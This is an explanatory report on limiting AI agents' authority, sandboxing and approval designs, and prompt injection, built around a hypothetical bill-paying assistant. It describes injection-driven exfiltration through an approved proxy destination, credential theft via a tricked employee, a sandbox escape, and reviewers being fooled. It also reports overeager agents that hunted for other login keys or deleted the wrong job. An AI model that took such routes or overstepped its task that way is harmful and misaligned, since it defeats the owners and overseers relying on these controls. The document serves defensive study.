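|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,200 to a listed supplier, this month's invoice | Allows | Allows | Allows | Paid |
| $7,500 to a listed supplier, this month's invoice | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Refused |
| $900 to a new supplier, this month's invoice | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Refused |
| $1,200 to a listed supplier, last month's invoice | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Refused |

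The manager can still make any of the refused payments personally. If the director lowers the cap to $3,000, the assistant's limit drops at once, even though nobody has edited the task. If the director raises the cap to $80,000, the assistant's limit rises only to $50,000, because the manager cannot pass on more authority than they have.

An organization may also want to forbid certain combinations of permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes setting an agent's permissions based on a ceiling for its role, the context of its task and a list of prohibited combinations. Such a list could stop the assistant from both changing which suppliers are approved and paying them, though it might safely do either one alone.

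Some software checks limits in sequence instead of taking their intersection. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against an organization's fixed rules and then, if those do not settle the matter, against rules written for the task. A fixed rule that forbids or explicitly allows a call ends the check, so the task rules cannot override it. If the company wrote its ceiling as "allow payments up to $5,000", the assistant could also pay last month's invoices, even if the task rules forbade it. For the task rules to apply, the company would have to write "forbid payments over $5,000" instead.

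The assistant may in turn hand part of its work to other agents. Each may receive at most the authority of the agent that delegates to it:

A(manager) ⊇ A(assistant) ⊇ A(helper)

A helper that looks up suppliers may need to read their records but has no reason to make payments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose host software fixes a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output. Sub-agents draw their authority from that ceiling, and the agent that delegates to them proposes how much to pass on. If hostile text has misled that agent, it may propose too much, but it cannot exceed the ceiling. Some tokens enforce such limits cryptographically, so that any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them.

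The helper takes instructions from the assistant, but its authority comes from the manager. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that the party who assigns a subtask may not be the principal for whom the whole chain acts. The company therefore needs a record of the chain, so that when the manager withdraws the grant, the helper loses its access too. This is more complicated when a helper serves two departments. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorization is still valid.

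### Two hundred payments of $4,900

The $5,000 cap doesn't limit the number of payments. Two hundred payments of $4,900 total $980,000, and each one is within the manager's authority, the company's policy and the task if it comes with an invoice dated this month. This could happen without fraud, for example if an assistant misread the bank's confirmations and paid the same invoice repeatedly.

Suppose the company adds a limit of $20,000 a month. Four payments of $4,900 come to $19,600, and the bank refuses the fifth. The reachable harm in a month, counting only the company's money, drops from whatever is in the account to $20,000. If the limit applies to each calendar month and the grant renews automatically, the assistant could still pay out $20,000 on the last day of one month and another $20,000 on the first day of the next. A limit over any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

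A system can check a cap on single payments by looking at each payment alone, but to enforce a cap on total spending it needs a record shared by every paying agent. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, suppose the assistant has spent $15,200 of a $20,000 monthly limit when two of its helpers check the total at the same moment. Each sees that $4,800 is left and pays a $4,800 invoice, bringing the total to $24,800. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining amount and reserve the amount of the payment in one indivisible step, so that the second helper finds nothing left.

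If the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives, the assistant does not know whether the payment went through. Ordinary software sends the same identifier with every attempt at a payment, so the bank can recognize duplicates. Zhou and Zhang argue that this works less well with agents, because an agent may respond to the failure by changing its plan. It might split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the new request would then lack the old identifier. Until the bank confirms what happened, the system should treat the money as possibly spent and keep it reserved. Revoking the grant would block another attempt but would not reveal whether the original one succeeded.

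Not every permission system can express such a limit. A Progent rule can check only the details of the current call, such as its amount and recipient. AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) cannot directly express even a cap on one purchase. Its designers would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under $200" as separate resources. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep budgets across calls, but for the bill-paying assistant, the natural place for the monthly limit is the bank, which sees every payment from the account.

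### Authority for a plan nobody has seen

Least privilege was hard to achieve long before there were agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. But the author of an ordinary payroll program can at least work out in advance which files it will open. A manager who asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices doesn't know what steps it will take. Halfway through, it may find that one invoice refers to a contract on a shared drive. If the manager has granted access to the whole drive just in case, an attacker who injects an instruction can use that access too, but otherwise the work stops until somebody responds to the assistant's request for access.

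A plan can also require more authority than the task does. Suppose the assistant can verify a supplier's bank details either by checking the company's records or by uploading the invoice to an online checking service. If the assistant chooses the online service, a system that grants exactly what the chosen plan requires will let it disclose the invoice, even though checking the company's records would disclose nothing. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for an adequate plan that uses the permissions they already have, and to request more only if they find none.

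A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two sets can each be enough for the same task and include no unnecessary permissions, although neither contains the other. One might let the assistant read the mailbox and the other the contracts folder. Someone at the company then has to decide which to expose.

Designers have used three approaches to set permissions when they do not know a system's plan in advance. The first is to apply fixed rules to every task, which is predictable, but the rules must be broad enough for the most demanding task. The second is to derive rules from each task. These rules can be tighter if they are based on a correct understanding of the task. The third is to start with little authority and widen it on request. Most systems combine these approaches.

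In Progent, a language model reads the manager's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what details, before any outside email has arrived. The model may propose changes to these rules as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. For example, restricting payments to one bank account would take effect automatically, but adding a recipient would need approval.

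MiniScope groups the operations of a service such as Gmail by OAuth scope, the unit in which the service grants access. It then looks for the set of scopes that covers every call in the agent's plan with the smallest total number of operations, adding up the count for each scope. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can open more operations than necessary. Suppose one call needs scope X or Y and another needs Y or Z, where X and Z open three operations each and Y opens four. The narrowest scopes are X and Z, which open six operations in total, but Y alone covers both calls and opens four. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way. After choosing the scopes, MiniScope asks the user to allow the new ones once, for the session or always.

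Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger. By this count, a scope with eight ways to read supplier records would be eight times as dangerous as one that can only send payments. Zhu and colleagues allow developers to substitute another measure, and the company would certainly have to.

AC4A lets users choose permissions themselves or have a language model choose them. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026, and a user can add one whenever the agent is denied access. In the most permissive mode, a language model grants any permission the agent lacks, which Sharma and Grossman say provides no security beyond keeping a log. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar entry could later delete another on the same date.

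Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, puts a price on extra authority. The agent has a small baseline for free. It may lease more within an envelope set by its owner, and a ceiling forbids some combinations altogether. The price per minute is

ρ = s · Σ (h × w)

where w is the power of each leased permission (in their example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), h rises when the agent keeps making requests, and s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. An agent with two of the three elements of such a combination pays triple, and it cannot buy the third at any price. More powerful permissions have shorter leases, with a maximum of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time, and when the budget is empty, the software that issues credentials withdraws everything above the baseline.

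In their simulated attack, a coding agent is asked to summarize some issues, but text in a public repository tells it to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth repository, the price has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The agent cannot afford the ninth, so the owner receives a single request that eventually covers 22 private repositories. The ceiling blocks publication throughout.

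These four designs have been tested very differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

| Design | Test | Security result | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, mainly with GPT-4o | Share of attacks that succeeded: on AgentDojo, 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it; on ASB, 70.3% without and 3.9% with | Little or no loss |
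| MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues | Artificial requests for ten real applications, and three simulated months of Gmail use | By design, no call runs outside the permissions granted | None expected if the plan stays within its permissions; 18% to 60% confirmation rate for users |
| AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman | Demonstrations with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking | Blocked forbidden requests that the researchers triggered by hand | No rate measured |
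| Elastic least privilege, by Parkinson and colleagues | A worked example with parameters chosen to illustrate the model | A mathematical bound on extra authority held over time | No rate measured |

Progent has the best evidence of stopping attacks, but its 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider rules. The solver's verdict therefore made no difference, and the result mostly shows that a language model can write good rules. Its initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes widened the rules and so needed a decision. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that hostile text in a tool's output might lead Progent to relax its own rules.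 The newer version requires approval for wider rules, which addresses that concern as long as the approver is paying attention.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and some later ones resist injected instructions better without added defenses. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 without protection and 0.5% of the time with Progent. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steered the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because limits on privilege cannot prevent a bad choice among permitted options. The false $900 invoice succeeds for the same reason.

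MiniScope also tests whether a language model could replace the solver. When asked to pick the smallest set of permissions, proprietary models reached 70 to 83% optimality and open ones 20 to 34%. These results favor computing permissions with a solver where a service publishes a clear list of scopes. MiniScope does not protect against misuse within a scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person when sending email is permitted.

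Nobody has tested elastic least privilege as a whole, but Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one of its ideas, that agents will choose weaker tools if they can see how powerful each one is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they ran eight models through 544 scenarios from the ToolPrivBench benchmark. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and the second succeeds. The researchers labeled every tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10.

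The labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 19.1% of scenarios with the labels, compared with 38.4% without them. But the share of scenarios in which it used one at some point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege and retry ordinary tools worked much better. The share of tasks the model finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, while the share it finished by any means fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

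Other models gave up more completed tasks when they avoided powerful tools. The labels alone cut the completion rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.0% to 45.2%. This model called tools that did not exist in 96 scenarios without the labels and in 296 with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, with or without labels, but finished only 19.9% of the tasks without any help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Stopping may be better for a company, since a person can fix a stalled payment more easily than a wrong one.

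Two smaller Qwen models used the powerful tools mainly because other tools failed. When every tool worked on the first try, they used a powerful one in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. If the bill-paying assistant behaves similarly, it is most likely to use more authority than it needs during an outage, when staff are busy and inclined to approve whatever gets the bills paid. The experiment did not prevent models from ignoring the labels, and it did not cover leases or budgets.

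Leases would not protect the company's money very well in any case. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that their bound limits how much authority an agent has and for how long, but not the harm it does. A payment takes seconds, so an agent with a 20-minute lease on the payment tool could empty the account, and the company would still need the limit on the monthly total. Their example ceiling also forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in one session. The bill-paying assistant needs all three, so it would need an exception or have to split its work into separate sessions.

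### Rules about tools and rules about effects

A Progent rule applies to a specific tool. The company can bar the payment tool from sending more than $5,000, but the assistant also has a browser, and a supplier's website may accept the company's credit card. Unless somebody writes a rule for the browser, the assistant can pay $8,000 there. An AC4A permission covers an action on a resource, however the agent reaches it. In the flight-booking demonstration, the agent was allowed to read June's calendar but not July's. This limit applied both when the agent called the calendar's programming interface and when it opened the calendar as a web page, where the software covered the forbidden parts before the agent could see them.

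Rules about effects depend on an accurate account of what each tool does. In AC4A, the application must supply a function that maps every call to the resources it touches. If that function lists only January's entries for a call that reads through mid-February, an agent with permission for January will also see the February entries. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these mappings their system's most significant practical limitation. A website redesign can suddenly make a mapping wrong, and any part of a page that nobody has mapped stays visible to the agent.

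Zhou and Zhang propose that every tool come with an effect contract, a description of the data it may read, the recipients it may send data to and the changes it may make elsewhere. Software could compare the contract with the company's policy before allowing a call. If a tool began forwarding invoices to an outside service, its contract would have to change even if its name and inputs did not. The condition they want to preserve is

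effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

This can fail even when every component works correctly. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, and the system records this accurately. It then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail, with no limit on the content or recipient. The mail server accepts the credential as valid and delivers the summary to anybody. The bill-paying assistant would have the same problem if "pay listed suppliers up to $5,000" became a bank login that allows payments without those limits. The limits would then exist only in the software between the assistant and the bank, and any route around that software would avoid them.

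The bank can enforce the totals whichever tool sends the money, but it cannot tell whether an invoice is genuine or dated this month. That check has to happen earlier, at a point where the software has access to the invoice and the purchase order.

Rules about tools also matter when several tools can produce the same result. In one ToolPrivBench scenario, an agent must record an employee's new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and bypass both steps. A rule that described only the changed record would allow either method. For the same reason, the company might let the bank enforce the totals and the list of recipients, and use rules about tools to ensure the assistant pays through the software that checks each invoice and logs the result.

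## Isolation, network limits and human approval

Requiring the bill-paying assistant to pay through the company's invoice-checking software works only if the assistant has no other way to pay. If it can run programs, it could write one that finds a stored bank login and contacts the bank directly. Software that checks the assistant's tool calls would record only that a program had started. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide by NVIDIA's security testers, points out that an application cannot monitor or control such a program once it is running. The guide therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every program no matter how it starts.

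### What each kind of isolation separates

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and send data over a network. Isolation methods differ mainly in whether the agent's programs share a kernel with everything else on the computer.

A process sandbox runs a program directly on the computer but with fewer rights. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) describes how the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, which also apply to any program the command starts. The agent works with the computer's real files and installed software, but the kernel blocks some of what the agent tries to do with them.

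A container gives a group of programs its own files, network settings and list of running programs, so they ordinarily cannot see the rest of the computer. Like a process sandbox, it usually shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let code in the container take over the whole machine. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. gVisor is a middle option that handles a container's requests in a separate kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a shared kernel but considers it potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

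None of these methods keeps data secret if the agent can send it anywhere. Egress control limits where the agent can send data and requests outside the sandbox. It usually routes all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an approved list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. An agent with an open network could send out any login keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change system settings to give itself a network connection.

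Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, describes a network limit that was too weak. An early Windows sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, used settings that directed programs to send their traffic to a dead address. Most common tools followed the settings, but any program that ignored them could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The replacement sandbox runs the agent's commands under a separate user account and uses the Windows firewall to block that account's traffic. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission, which the team had hoped to avoid.

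### Three designs for different users

Developers rarely explain their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison praised Anthropic's May 2026 account of containing Claude as an exception. It describes three products, each with a different boundary:

| Product | Isolation in May 2026 | What the agent can reach | What the user must judge | Main cost |
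|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service that also runs code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the session and any connected services | Nothing about individual commands | No lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, for programmers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | Whether commands that need approval are safe | The user's attention |
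| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user shares and services the user connects | Which folders to share | Starting and running a virtual machine |

The container behind claude.ai uses gVisor, and its files disappear after each session. It mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another. A company could safely use such a container to extract figures from an invoice, but would have to make the payment outside it.

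Claude Code needs access to a programmer's own files and tools to be very useful. The first release had no sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask for permission before changing them, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this reasonable because programmers can usually tell what a command will do, but within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, which lets Claude Code run most commands without asking.

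The protection Claude's sandbox provides still depends heavily on its settings. Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, says the sandbox is off by default. When it is on, it restricts the shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) that Claude runs and the programs they start, but not Claude's own file and web tools. Sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer, including stored login keys, unless the user blocks this. *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, adds that Claude may ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, though an administrator can turn this option off. For unsupervised work, Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient and recommends running the whole program inside an isolated environment.

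Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge commands, so it put the agent in a virtual machine with access only to the folders they shared. A folder could be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. At first the program that directs the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved this program outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says the change made little difference to security.

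By October 2026, Cowork ran in the cloud by default, and only existing desktop installations could still use the local virtual machine. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, explained that users disliked the local machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox, whose traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app can provide it from a folder the user has connected, but Anthropic's servers then process the file. A company that must keep its suppliers' bank details on its own machines might therefore prefer the older design.

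### OpenAI's design for Codex

Codex has much the same reach as a sandboxed Claude Code. By default it can read almost any file and write in the project folder, but it cannot use the internet. The main difference is that its sandbox is on from the start. OpenAI considered a disposable virtual machine for Windows, but Wiesen rejected it because Codex needs the programmer's real project and tools, and because the home edition of Windows does not include that virtual machine. Anthropic accepted a similar loss of convenience for Cowork, where it could not expect users to check commands.

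OpenAI (2026) adds limits to its own staff's use of Codex that individual users cannot override. Codex may connect to expected destinations, must ask before connecting to unfamiliar ones, and is blocked from some others. Certain harmless commands may run outside the sandbox without approval. When Codex asks to do anything else outside the sandbox, a second AI system reviews the request. It can approve low-risk actions, and riskier ones if the user has given enough authorization. All other requests go to a person.

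Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer in Claude Code, but the reviewer can operate without a sandbox. If it misses a dangerous command, that command may have the same access as the user. OpenAI's reviewer handles requests to leave a sandbox, so a mistake usually exposes only what that one request covers.

### Why people approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Anthropic's May account reported that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These rates do not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

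An experiment in the August article is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and, partway through, replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the experiment measured, and nothing dangerous would run if they approved the command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

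The automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Although the testers may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less, the gap is very large.

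Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session. Many requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request included too little information to judge, such as a short command without any explanation of what the script behind it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain the necessary information. "Pay $900 to Harper Supplies" looks harmless to a bookkeeper who does not know that somebody changed the supplier's bank details yesterday.

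People also seem to overestimate their own care. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

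Many users respond to approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company that adds approval requests for safety may therefore end up with weaker limits than before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model rather than a study of people. In the model, a reviewer becomes less careful with every request, so sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending only some.

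An agent inside a sandbox can work without asking for permission at each step. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. This figure doesn't show how much harm sandboxing prevented or whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, though they have more time to do so.

### Leaving approval to another model

The automated reviewer in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent oversteps its task while trying to help. In one case, an agent looked for other login keys after its own failed. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the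 closest matching name.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on only 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. Even if these actions were a random sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 70% and 91%. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 89% in the later experiment is not directly comparable, because the planted commands there were clearly dangerous.

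In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. With the bill-paying assistant, a reviewer might treat "please get these paid today" as permission to send money to a changed bank account. The reviewer is also an opaque system, and if it runs on a model similar to the assistant's, both may misread the same invoice.

Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users had chosen which to use, so differences in the kind of work they were doing may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes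 changes to live systems.

### When asking a person still helps

People seem to pay more attention when questions are less frequent and easier to understand. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it offered for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they were inconvenient rather than dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving a whole plan is also one way to reduce interruptions. But plan approval would not help much if the assistant learned of a supplier's new bank account only after the bookkeeper had approved the plan.

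Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven, but how often they approved an action depended on what it was:

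| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% |

Yan's participants did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, although the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which should have been refused, and the consequences were familiar from daily life. Even so, about a third of the participants approved a permanent deletion that nobody had requested.

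Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and reviewed every action individually. The group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. An "ask" rule therefore depends on the answer somebody gives later, while a "never" rule blocks the action even when that person is distracted.

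Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and within the person's ability to judge. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a month and eight of them name a new bank account. A bookkeeper who must approve every payment can easily miss the eight dangerous ones. If the software requests approval only for those eight, it can show the old and new account numbers side by side and have the bookkeeper call the supplier on a number already in the company's records. The call gives the bookkeeper information that a false email could not have altered. The bookkeeper can't judge whether the assistant should be allowed to run a particular command on a server, so the company should settle that in advance.

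NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval every time an action would cross the isolation boundary, because an attacker could later exploit a saved approval. This is practical only if such requests are rare. NVIDIA also recommends prohibitions that no user can override, which would still hold if someone persuaded a user to approve an exception.

### Harm through permitted routes

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction. The task looked like ordinary help for a colleague but included sending the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses relied on what the user wanted, and here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Asking the employee for approval would probably not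 have helped, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or by blocking the outgoing request. It has since added sending code or secrets to outsiders to the actions that the automated reviewer should never approve. To do this, a user must now turn the reviewer off or run the command personally. That makes the trick harder, though a persuasive message could still lead an employee to take either step.

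In the other case, outsiders showed that data could leave Cowork through an approved destination. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so the proxy allowed traffic to it. Through a prompt injection, hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The sandbox and the proxy both worked as designed. In terms of the earlier bound on expected loss, the harm came from permitted actions that nobody had counted.

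Anthropic had treated its list of approved destinations as a filter on where data could go. It now recommends treating each entry as a grant of every function available at that destination. If D is the set of approved destinations and F(d) is everything the agent can do at destination d, the agent's authority over the network is the union of these functions:

network authority = ⋃ F(d), for every d in D

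Approving a bank's website for the bill-paying assistant may let it add users and raise limits as well as make payments. A mail server is even harder to restrict by destination, because it is a single destination to the proxy but will forward messages to any address. The company would need a separate rule about recipients.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork by requiring requests to Anthropic's service to carry the session's own token, so uploads to another account now fail. The proxy has to read the traffic to check this. As of May 2026, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox did not read traffic and checked only the name of the destination. Anthropic warned that approving a broad site could let data out.

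Approval can also come too late. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything, because the program processed parts of a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers start-up as well as normal operation. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying this processing until the user answers.

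In May, Anthropic said that widely used components such as hypervisors had held up and that the weak points were its own additions. In July, outside researchers reported that Cowork's local virtual machine had not confined the agent to its shared folder. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* says that Anthropic issued no specific patch, though running Cowork in the cloud by default removed that escape route. Mature components are still a good choice, but a company's estimate of q must cover how its components work together.

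### What isolation hides from the company

Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs, file changes and connections. When business customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked the software from monitoring activity inside it, so the whole machine appeared as a single program. Moving Cowork to the cloud did not solve this, because the work no longer happens on the company's computers.

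A tighter boundary can make it harder to notice problems inside it. Anthropic offers activity logs that administrators can collect and review, but it conceded in its May account that retrieving logs afterward is not the same as live monitoring. A company using the agent also has to rely on the agent's supplier for much of its evidence, whereas its own security software would provide an independent record.

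However, an agent's logs can contain information that ordinary security software lacks. OpenAI records Codex's instructions, tool results and approval decisions, and the connections that its network proxy allowed or blocked. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm, another AI system uses these records to work out what the user had asked for, and human staff review its analysis. Codex's sandbox runs on the ordinary computer, so OpenAI can compare the logs with the security software's records, whereas a company using Cowork has only the logs.

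Even a complete log may not reveal a theft. Anthropic notes that if hostile text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorized request. The company using the bill-paying assistant can keep independent records where actions leave the sandbox. The bank keeps its own list of payments, the mail server can log every recipient, and a company proxy can record each connection. Together, these records would let the bookkeeper compare the money that left the account with the invoices, though they would not show why the assistant paid a supplier.

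## Untrusted information and what an agent may do after reading it

When the bill-paying assistant pays the wrong person, it will often be because of something it read. It has to read an invoice before paying it, so it cannot avoid text written by strangers. Vetting its tools does not solve this, because, as Anthropic notes, a connector (the software that links an agent to another service) can pass every malware check and still bring in a hostile document.

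### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the manager's request and the text of an email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

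Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. No known method reliably makes a model obey one part of its input while treating another only as data, according to *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025).

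An agent told to ignore every instruction it finds would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is also a set of outside instructions, which an agent has to follow to use the tool. They suggest judging a change of task by who wrote the text that prompted it and how large the change is. For example, an agent paying an invoice should quote the reference number the sender asks for, but it should not switch to a new bank account at the same sender's request without a check.

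### How often injection still works

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and models have become much better at it. The figures given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 are no longer the latest. VentureBeat reports results for the older Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's documentation, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that OpenAI published in October. The Claude Code result comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, and Willison discusses it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

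| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Without safeguards, 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; with safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts |
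| Claude Code's automated reviewer with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 (July 2026) | 72 scenarios, ten attempts each | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material | 2.87% |

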